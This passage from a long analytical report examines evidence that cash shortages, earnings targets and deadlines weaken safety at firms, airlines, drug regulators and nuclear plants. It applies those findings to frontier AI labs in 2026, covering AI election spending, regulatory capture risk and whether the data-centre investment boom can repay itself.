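Cohn and Wardlaw tested the effect of cash more directly by using three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 tax break let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The financial crisis hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due when banks had stopped lending. Oil price changes helped or hurt companies that owned both oil wells and other businesses, and the study looked at injuries in the other businesses.

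In all three cases, injuries fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changes injuries by 8 to 12 per cent. But the tax break and the crisis changed cash flow by less than a third of that amount, so the detected changes in injuries were only about 2 to 3 per cent. The oil test relied on 19 companies, and in the crisis test the two groups' injury rates were already on different trends before the crisis began. Each test is weak alone, but all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by coincidence.

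A firm that is short of cash may even skip precautions that would pay for themselves. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that each injury costs a firm about $99,000 in value. Wardlaw told Insurance Journal (2016) that the costs of injuries, such as lawsuits and trouble hiring, build up over the long term, while debts come due every quarter. Skipping precautions can also lead to deaths. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made because of pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

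Lenders do not necessarily prevent this. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse at companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives creditors more say over how a company is run. The study attributes the decline to cost cuts that creditors demanded. But Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the earlier study's sample was small, and that a firm can cut spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

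### Companies trying to meet a target

A profitable company can also let safety slip if it is about to miss an earnings target. Analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and investors can react badly to even a small shortfall. eBay's shares fell 22 per cent when its earnings for one quarter of 2004 were a penny a share below analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at firms that met or just beat their forecasts with injuries at firms that missed or comfortably beat them.

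About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that only just met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. That is a difference of about 12 per cent, in data covering 2002 to 2011. The difference was larger where firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, or had got more output from each worker. The main weakness of this evidence is that firms do not narrowly meet their forecasts at random. A company that always works its staff hard might meet more targets and injure more people, even if the pressure to meet a particular target did not make it less careful.

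Airlines show a similar pattern. According to BYU, Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than their recent performance. For every 10 per cent by which results differed from the airline's profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7 per cent less likely. A plausible explanation is that managers close to a target think a small saving will get them there, while managers far below it do not.

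This seems to contradict Rose, who found that airlines became less safe as profits fell. But Rose's equation could only show accidents rising or falling steadily with profit, so it could not have detected a peak in the middle. The two studies also cover periods that don't overlap. Both could be partly right if being short of money and being close to a target each make an airline less careful.

Private-equity buyouts help to separate the effects of debt on safety from those of market pressure. In a buyout of a listed company, an investment firm buys all the shares, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and takes the company off the stock market. The company then has more debt but no quarterly forecasts to meet. If debt affects safety more than market pressure does, injuries should rise after a buyout. Cohn said in the Buyouts article *Take-privates may make companies safer* that the researchers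 had more or less expected such a rise.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injuries at companies after private equity buyouts. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11 to 15 per cent. Layoffs in dangerous jobs do not explain the improvement, because the companies cut more jobs at their safer workplaces. They also had fewer safety violations after the buyouts, which makes it less likely that they were hiding injuries.

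In an earlier draft of the paper, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) found no such fall when the company was already private. Those companies also got new owners, but they had not been under stock market pressure. They also linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from pressure for short-term results. This is the best evidence that growth pressure can harm safety separately from debt, and that its effect can be larger than debt's. Its main weakness is that private-equity firms choose what to buy, and may have picked listed companies whose problems were easy to fix.

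### Reviewers with a deadline

The people who check a product can also come under pressure. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to prove dangerous. After the FDA found mistakes in the data, Carpenter published new figures, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later received the FDA's strongest safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs.

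This finding is too fragile to rely on. Those percentages come to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings and said the FDA had missed many others. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, later re-analysed a follow-up study by Carpenter's group. It corrected errors in the data, accounted for other differences between the drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had been an FDA economist when the dispute began, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

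*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines informal deadlines. In a sample covering the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19 per cent of drug approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly through the year. In the American and European data, drugs approved just before the end of a month or year, or before a major holiday, had more reports of harm. These drugs did not seem unusually complex, and the result held after accounting for the disease and the year. The reports are an imperfect measure of safety, because a widely used drug generates more of them regardless of how carefully regulators reviewed it.

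None of the regulators had a formal quota to meet by the end of December. They seem to have hurried because they wanted to finish their pending work. A lab with plenty of money could hurry its safety tests for an equally weak reason, such as a conference date, and so could outside testers.

More time for review may improve safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American nuclear reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. Regulators probably spend longest on the reactors that worry them most, which would tend to hide any benefit. The result held under many statistical controls, but the delays were not random, so something else about those reactors could still explain it.

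### Nuclear plants with profit-seeking owners

The nuclear industry provides the best-known case in which stronger profit incentives did not seem to reduce safety. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Critics feared that the new owners would save money on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that utilities had kept:

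effect of sale = change at sold reactors − change at unsold reactors

This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The reactors also produced more electricity.

Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took better care of their plants because shutdowns cost them more. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever it stops. A one-gigawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If it earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, a 30-day shutdown costs the owner about $22 million, plus any repairs. The old utilities had less to lose because regulators set prices that covered their costs.

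The evidence that the sales made reactors safer is weak. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Neither study found that the sales made reactors more dangerous. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* reports a similar conclusion from a study of deregulated US airlines and railways and Britain's nuclear industry.

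Hausman warns that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. The result might also not hold at a plant that is about to close, because an owner with no future profits to protect has less reason to pay for repairs.

### What makes safety worth paying for

A precaution is worth this much to a profit-seeking company:

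value to the company = reduction in the chance of an accident × loss the company itself would bear

The second term varies greatly between industries.

| | Who suffers the harm | How visible it is | Who inspects | Whether an accident stops revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Crashes are obvious, near misses less so | A national regulator | Partly, through lost aircraft and bookings |
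| Workplaces | Employees | Employers keep injury records | A regulator, but many sites get few visits | Seldom |
| Nuclear plants | Staff and neighbours | Operators report many faults | A regulator that can close the plant | Yes, if the reactor shuts down |
| Medicines | Patients | Side effects may take years to appear | A regulator, before sale | Only if sales fall or the drug is withdrawn |
| Frontier labs | Users, other companies and the public | Some break-ins are obvious, much misuse is hidden | New regulators with limited staff | Seldom so far |

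The injury studies support this explanation. Caskey and Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised compensation costs more, and at firms with many government contracts. Governments often refuse to buy from companies with poor safety records. Unions, higher compensation costs and government buyers each made injuries harder for managers to ignore.

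Employees can do this only if they can speak safely. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied American states that stopped employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation for injuries. Injuries there fell substantially, and the spread of these protections explains 14 per cent of the fall in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994.

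Customers are a less reliable source of pressure. Savage argues that safety may be an airline's most important quality, yet airlines seldom compete on it openly because of market failures. Passengers have a much more direct interest in avoiding a crash than most of an AI lab's customers have in preventing a stranger from making a weapon, so getting labs to compete on safety probably requires help from regulators.

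### Which conditions hold for frontier labs

Accidents at frontier labs have so far interrupted training more than sales. For example, ChatGPT kept running throughout OpenAI's training pause in September 2026. A nuclear operator, by contrast, loses revenue every day its reactor is shut down.

A regulator could change this by suspending unsafe models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day. If a serious incident led governments to suspend all its models for 30 days, the company would lose about $5.5 billion in sales and still owe most of its computing bills. A precaution that cut the chance of such a suspension by five percentage points would therefore be worth roughly $280 million to the company, about two-thirds of its estimated quarterly spending on safety compute.

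This incentive covers only harm that a regulator would notice and trace to the lab. After a break-in at another company, the victim can complain. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, investigators may never learn which model it was, or may learn too late for a suspension to matter. European regulators can already order a model off the market, but they have few staff, and American fines are tiny compared with a lab's revenue. Labs are therefore more like the factories in the injury studies than like nuclear plants. If the largest airlines stayed safe in bad years because inspectors watched them closely, a large lab with little inspection cannot expect the same result.

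The studies of cash shortage do not apply well to Anthropic in 2026, because it has far more cash than it needs for the next year's bills. The studies of targets are more relevant, because Google and Amazon have tied some of their funding to revenue targets or other milestones, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November. Its stock market listing exposes managers to the kind of pressure that the buyouts removed. The founders' control of the general shareholder vote should soften that pressure, but a fall in the share price would still hurt employees who hold shares.

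OpenAI, which is still burning cash, faces both kinds of pressure. Google DeepMind is less exposed to either. Alphabet has to satisfy the stock market too, but a late model would probably hurt its profits much less than those of a company that sells little else.

The measured effects are modest. If growth pressure raised the risk of a serious AI incident by 12 per cent, as Caskey and Ozel found for injuries, a 5 per cent yearly chance would become 5.6 per cent. That increase is worth avoiding, but it is smaller than most differences between experts' estimates of AI risk. The true effect could be much larger or smaller, because all these studies count fairly common accidents, and a company may treat the risk of an unlikely catastrophe differently from the risk of injuring a worker.

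Slow growth can also lead to a cash shortage unusually fast at a lab with large fixed contracts. An ordinary company that grows more slowly than investors hoped can remain profitable for years. But Anthropic's scheduled quarterly payments from late 2027 average about 70 per cent more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic stopped growing, it would soon be using its savings to pay for computing, and managers would have to find cuts while trying to win back investors.

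## Whether the size of the investment makes regulation harder

Frontier labs are easy to find, and governments could give themselves the power to stop unsafe work there, as they already can at nuclear plants. But a government may not want to slow the labs down. It may depend on AI investment for economic growth and rising share prices, face companies with plenty of money to spend on elections, or fear that any delay would help China.

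### How much the economy depends on the boom

Companies in the United States spend about $840 billion a year, roughly 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than railways, highways or telecommunications took during their booms, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*.

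Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, used a Federal Reserve model of the American economy to estimate how different GDP would be without the boom. He counted only data-centre spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but in the model it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

The effect is small because GDP measures what a country produces. A $1 million server from Taiwan adds $1 million to American investment, but statisticians then subtract $1 million for the import. Furman assumes that 75 per cent of the extra spending goes on imports, including close to 90 per cent of the spending on computers but only about 10 per cent of the spending on construction. The part left for American producers is

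1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The boom in AI shares has added about as much again, because people spend more when their investments rise in value. Together, the building and the share gains have raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession. Furman stresses that this is only one model.

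A safety rule would probably not end the boom. If it cut the extra spending and the share gains by a tenth, GDP would be about 0.06 per cent lower on Furman's figures, which is a weak economic reason not to regulate frontier labs.

Politicians may believe that the economy depends on AI much more than this. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by three Federal Reserve economists that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 per cent annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026. That is a third of growth, but three months at that rate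 raises GDP by less than 0.2 per cent. A president who remembers the 92 per cent figure will probably be more reluctant to regulate AI than one who has read Furman's later estimate.

### The market fall of 5 November 2026

Falling share prices can put pressure on a government much sooner than falling GDP can. On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data-centre construction. Two days later, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4 per cent, its worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq-100, which includes many of the largest technology companies, fell 6.4 per cent and lost about $2.3 trillion in value, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

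Investors had reason to connect the fall with the vote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had warned of short bans on building that could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD lost 9.3 and 17.3 per cent, while the hyperscalers Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2 to 4 per cent. Fear of a construction pause would produce that pattern, because a pause would reduce chip designers' sales but leave the hyperscalers with more cash.

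The timing is harder to explain. Investors already knew the election result on Wednesday, when the Dow Jones index rose 3 per cent. *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100 had already fallen more than 10 per cent from its peak by Monday, before vote counting began. On Thursday, investors were also reacting to weak phone-chip sales at Qualcomm and hints from Federal Reserve officials of further interest-rate rises.

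AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) adds that AI shares had been swinging for months because of high borrowing costs and fears of a bubble. But yields on ten-year government bonds fell that day, so a new rise in long-term borrowing costs did not trigger the sell-off. The election probably contributed, but nobody can say how much.

A governor considering a moratorium now has to expect to be blamed for the next fall in the market. Rules on testing models might cause much less alarm, because construction could continue. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei called for such rules, although other news may have been the cause.

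### What AI companies spend on elections

A lab with billions of dollars of sales at stake can afford to campaign against a rule. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they act independently of candidates, spent $27.9 million on the industry's side in 2026. By the rough estimate earlier, a six-week delay might cost Anthropic $2.8 billion in sales. The industry's spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such delay at one large lab by one percentage point.

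But some of the industry's money supports regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, gives these totals as of 6 November:

| Groups | Aim | Main donors | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its allies | Light regulation under one federal law that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25m each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25m) | $27.9m | Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it chose |
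| Public First | Binding rules for frontier labs | Anthropic ($40m) | $44.4m, including the groups below | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Making the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Included above | All 11 of their targets lost |

Andreessen and Horowitz are venture capitalists, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A commercially successful company can therefore fund safety campaigns as well as safety research, though Anthropic might also gain from rules its rivals find harder to meet.

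Other counts differ. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the spending of all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts donations instead, and finds that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million by September. The super PAC totals exclude direct lobbying of officials, which continues after an election and attracts less attention.

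Leading the Future looked far more powerful at the start of the campaign. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the group received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Its recent gifts include $200,000 to support a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

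Leading the Future's most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. The spending could still have deterred other state legislators from writing similar laws.

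The network's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The pro-safety groups also achieved less than their results suggest. Most of the candidates they helped to defeat were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many would probably have lost anyway. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, which may leave the safety movement with fewer allies in that party.

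The AI industry had a successful model to copy. Cryptocurrency companies spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But crypto groups, like AI groups, did badly in 2026. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), most of the crypto and AI money in races where it could have made a difference backed losers. Money seems to buy more influence over subjects that few voters care about, and by November many voters cared about data centres.

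### Why the boom creates opposition

Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim nevertheless thinks AI decided few races beyond the ballot measures and some local contests.

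People who never use AI can see the cost of the boom in their electricity bills. A utility that builds a power line for a data centre may recover the cost from all its customers. Suppose the line costs $1 billion and the utility has a million customers. Spread over 20 years, that is $50 a year for each customer, before interest. If the developer cancels the project after construction has started, those customers could be paying for a line that nobody needs.

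The boom raises other prices too. Federal Reserve researchers Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres had become more expensive, while the effects on jobs and productivity were still small. Buyers of phones and computers compete with data centres for the same memory. Furman adds that the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which hurts house building. Many people therefore pay slightly more because of the boom, and much of the gain goes to owners of technology shares.

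President Trump has said that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. Some towns would lose tax revenue and construction work by rejecting them, but residents who expect higher bills and few permanent jobs are hard to persuade.

Opposition to data centres does not automatically make AI safer. The power to refuse planning permission does not let a county test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and the developer may build elsewhere. If enough places refused, labs would have to train with less compute than they had planned, which could give safety researchers more time. Labs would also have less capacity to sell, which would increase the financial pressure on those with large fixed bills.

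### Rivalry with China

A moratorium on American data centres would not slow construction in China. Gage writes that Leading the Future's backers extend this objection to regulation in general, which they believe helps China. American labs buy their chips with revenue and investors' money, both of which could shrink if rules delay new models. The labs would then buy fewer chips while their Chinese competitors continued as before.

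A large investment boom makes this argument more persuasive, because the companies can present their own sales as a national asset. Even advocates of regulation accept part of it. Amodei has written that Anthropic and the Trump administration both want America to secure its lead in AI development.

How much a rule shortens the American lead over China depends on how long it delays American labs. On the estimates given earlier, the 60- to 90-day rule that Amodei supports would shorten a six-month lead by about two months if China did not slow down at all. A one-year pause would eliminate the lead.

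Rivalry with China is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against testing or disclosure. It is even an argument for some regulation, such as requiring labs to protect their models from theft, since a stolen model would let a rival catch up with the United States at once.

### What the labs asked of government in 2026

OpenAI responded to the election within two days. On 5 November it repeated a promise to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). It offered financial guarantees to protect other customers if it cancelled a project, and said it would use less power when demand was high. It also promised to publish its construction plans and stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements,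 with exceptions for security and trade secrets.

OpenAI asked lawmakers to make some of this compulsory. Developers would have to cover their own electricity costs and would face limits on their use of non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI also wanted incentives for companies that cut their power use when demand is high. Google made a similar promise about power costs the same day, for a new site in Wyoming, and Anthropic had made one in February.

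These promises cost little compared with delay. Doubling the electricity bill of the one-gigawatt site priced earlier would add about as much to a year's costs as leaving finished hardware idle for five weeks during a local permit dispute. The proposals would protect residents but do nothing about dangerous models. The legislation Amodei proposed at the end of November would constrain the labs' main work far more.

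Labs also have to consider how a government might treat them if they resist it. In February, Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that in August a federal court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. An appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

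Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. A lab that refuses work on safety grounds can therefore lose more than the contract itself.

### What would show capture

Regulatory capture means that officials serve the industry they oversee at the public's expense. Favourable treatment alone does not prove capture. According to the Cato Institute, AI hardware enters the United States almost free of tariffs, largely because Trump exempted it in mid-2025. The exemption helped companies building data centres, but a government that wanted more investment might have granted it without any lobbying.

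Better evidence would be a safety rule that officials weakened after companies threatened to invest elsewhere. New York cut the RAISE Act's fines and dropped its clause on distilled models, which is consistent with capture but also with an effort to match California's law. Drafts, meeting records and letters from companies could show which explanation is right.

Congress will provide another test in 2027. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the proposed FRONTIER Act with Republican Jay Obernolte, argues that her party should not wait until 2028 to pass the protections voters supported (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Hashim expects a stronger law, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. It would still need Trump's signature, and Democrats may disagree about what they want.

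Lobbyists could accept strict rules on electricity bills in return for weak rules on models, because voters would see their bills but have little way of judging safety tests on models. A federal law that overrode state safety laws without setting an equivalent standard would be a clearer warning sign, especially if its sponsors justified it as protecting investment.

Regulators can also be captured after a strong law has passed. The EU's power to withdraw dangerous models, for example, has little effect if officials hesitate to use it for fear of losing data centres. One year without enforcement would be weak evidence of capture, because investigations take time and a new office may lack staff. Repeated serious incidents without any penalty would be much stronger evidence.

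Anthropic's size did not protect it in June 2026, when the government's export-control order took its Fable 5 model off the market while the company was preparing to list its shares at a value of nearly $1 trillion, as Semafor reported. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected the government to intervene. But Anthropic was already in conflict with the White House, so the order does not show that officials would have done the same to a company they liked. To find out, researchers would have to compare how the government treats different labs after similar incidents, and check whether labs that donate to its allies or build in politically important states are treated more leniently.

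## Whether the investment boom is overextended

AI investment may not pay off, though politicians who protect it from regulation assume that it will. A boom is overextended when likely revenue is too low to repay investors on the agreed terms, and by late 2026 many investors feared that the AI boom had reached that point. Some called it a bubble, a word that can mean that share prices are too high, that companies are building too much capacity, or that some borrowers will be unable to repay their debts.

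### What people mean by a bubble

A share price depends on the profits investors expect for many years ahead. If investors expect profits to grow tenfold and profits grow only fivefold, the shares will probably fall even though the company is thriving and its data centres are full. Cisco sold much of the equipment that carried the early internet. Its shares lost more than 80 per cent of their value after March 2000 and took about 25 years to regain their peak, yet the company kept growing and paying its debts.

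A rich company such as Alphabet can also build far too much and still repay its lenders. A borrower might miss its payments even when capacity is scarce, if its data centre opened a year late or its only tenant lost its customers.

| Claim | What would support it | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Shares are too expensive | Profits fall short of what prices imply | Shareholders across the industry |
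| Companies are building too much | Chips sit idle and rental prices collapse | Owners of data centres |
| Some borrowers cannot pay | Missed payments, or lenders who refuse to renew loans | The borrower's shareholders, then its lenders |

### What a year of building has to earn

A simple formula gives the yearly revenue that would repay an investment:

R = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L) / m

K is the sum invested, r the yearly return investors require, L the number of years the assets last, and m the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. The terms before m give the equal yearly payment, as on a mortgage, that returns the investors' money with interest by the time the assets wear out. Dividing by m gives the yearly revenue needed to cover that payment.

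Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend about $730 billion on capex in 2026. If investors require 10 per cent, the assets last five years and 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs, then

$730 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−5) ≈ $193 billion

$193 billion ÷ 0.6 ≈ $321 billion

Customers would have to pay $321 billion a year for five years to repay what the four companies spent in 2026 alone. If the assets lasted three years, customers would have to pay $489 billion a year.

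Both figures are upper bounds on what AI has to earn from this spending, if the assumptions about returns and running costs are right. This is because some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and because buildings last much longer than chips. Fitzgerald quotes Google as saying that about 65 per cent of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. The table applies that split to all four companies, uses a 20-year life for the buildings, and then excludes a quarter of the spending on the assumption that it is unrelated to AI.

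| Assumptions | Equipment lasts 5 years | Equipment lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| All spending is for AI, and buildings last no longer than equipment | $321bn | $489bn |
| 35% goes on buildings that last 20 years | $259bn | $368bn |
| Same split, but only three-quarters of the spending is for AI | $194bn | $276bn |
| As in the top row, but running costs take 60% of revenue instead of 40% | $481bn | $734bn |

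The required return matters less than chip life or running costs. Raising it from 10 to 15 per cent increases what customers would have to pay each year from $321 billion to $363 billion. A delay in revenue has a larger effect than that increase. If the data centres earned nothing in their first year, customers would have to pay about $422 billion a year over the remaining four.

The calculation covers only one year of spending by four companies. Fitzgerald thinks the same four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Under the assumptions that gave $194 billion, that spending would require another $266 billion in annual revenue, bringing the total for the two years of spending to $460 billion a year. Oracle, the Chinese cloud companies and smaller data-centre owners need revenue too.

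### What customers pay for AI

These totals include only money from outside customers. When a lab pays Microsoft for computing, Microsoft records revenue, but adding that revenue to the lab's sales would count the same customers' money twice.

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's reached $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second quarter, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's figures. Their combined revenue of $27 billion a quarter is equivalent to $108 billion a year, which is a third of the $321 billion and a little over half of the $194 billion.

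The $108 billion leaves out Google's sales of its own AI, Microsoft's AI products and any extra advertising that AI brings to Meta. The companies seldom report this income separately, so the exact size of the gap is unknown. OpenAI's figure also excludes sales of its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, while Anthropic includes such sales and pays the partners about 16 per cent, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic's method suits the break-even calculation better, because the partners' cut also helps to pay for data centres.

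In September OpenAI led investors to believe that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was approaching $70 billion, but it later gave a figure of almost $50 billion. Reuters' source said the higher number came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's method. If the higher number is a fair estimate of what customers paid, the two labs together were earning nearly $140 billion a year, still well short of the $194 billion.

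### Why the boom may be overextended

Sales have to grow quickly for the data centres to pay for themselves. If the two labs' $108 billion doubled every year, it would pass $460 billion in just over two years. At 50 per cent growth a year, it would take about three and a half years, by which time chips bought in 2026 with a five-year life would be near the end of it. The labs do not have to earn the whole sum alone, but it keeps rising because the four hyperscalers plan to spend more each year.

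Company accounts may make the investment look more profitable than it is. A company that spends $100 billion on servers and expects them to last six years deducts about $17 billion a year from its profits. If the servers become obsolete after three, the true cost is about $33 billion a year, and shareholders learn this only when the company writes off the rest. Google's six-year estimate could still be right if old chips remain useful. In the earlier calculation with longer-lived buildings, the required revenue is $232 billion a year if equipment lasts six years and $368 billion if it lasts three.

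Investors also pay for part of the current demand. 杨 reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150 per cent in the second quarter to −109 per cent in the third, when it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Its loss still grew slightly, from an implied $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. OpenAI was becoming more efficient, but it still needed outside money to cover about half its costs, and some of that money went to the companies that build and equip its data centres.

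Circular deals between labs and their suppliers make demand harder to judge from outside. The European Central Bank said in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". If investors subsidise the work that fills a data centre, heavy use is good evidence that people like the product but not that they will pay enough to cover its cost.

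Meta's agent Muse takes a great deal of computing to run, and Meta expects it to become profitable only after large cost savings and more revenue. The company told investors that it hopes to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year. If it succeeds, the same usage would require less than a tenth of the chips. That would help Meta's profits but leave chips idle unless people used Muse far more.

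### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Two earlier booms also built useful things faster than customers could pay for them. In the 1840s British investors rushed to buy shares in new railways, often paying a deposit of about a tenth of the price and owing the rest whenever the company called for it. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at around 7 per cent of national income. That is well above the 3.63 per cent of GDP that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for American data centres, but his figure is an eight-year average, not a peak.

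Railway traffic kept growing, but the new lines competed for it and returns on capital fell. By 1850 railway shares had lost roughly two-thirds of their value. Many investors still had to pay the remaining instalments on their shares as prices fell, much as a lab with long compute contracts would still owe rent if its sales fell short.

American telephone and internet companies spent more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in the five years after Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1996. Many based their plans on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling roughly every year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. Demand grew very fast but still fell far short of what the companies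 had planned for.

| Boom | Spending | Losses | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% of national income at the 1847 peak | Shares fell by roughly two-thirds | More than 6,000 miles of line from projects authorised in 1844–46 |
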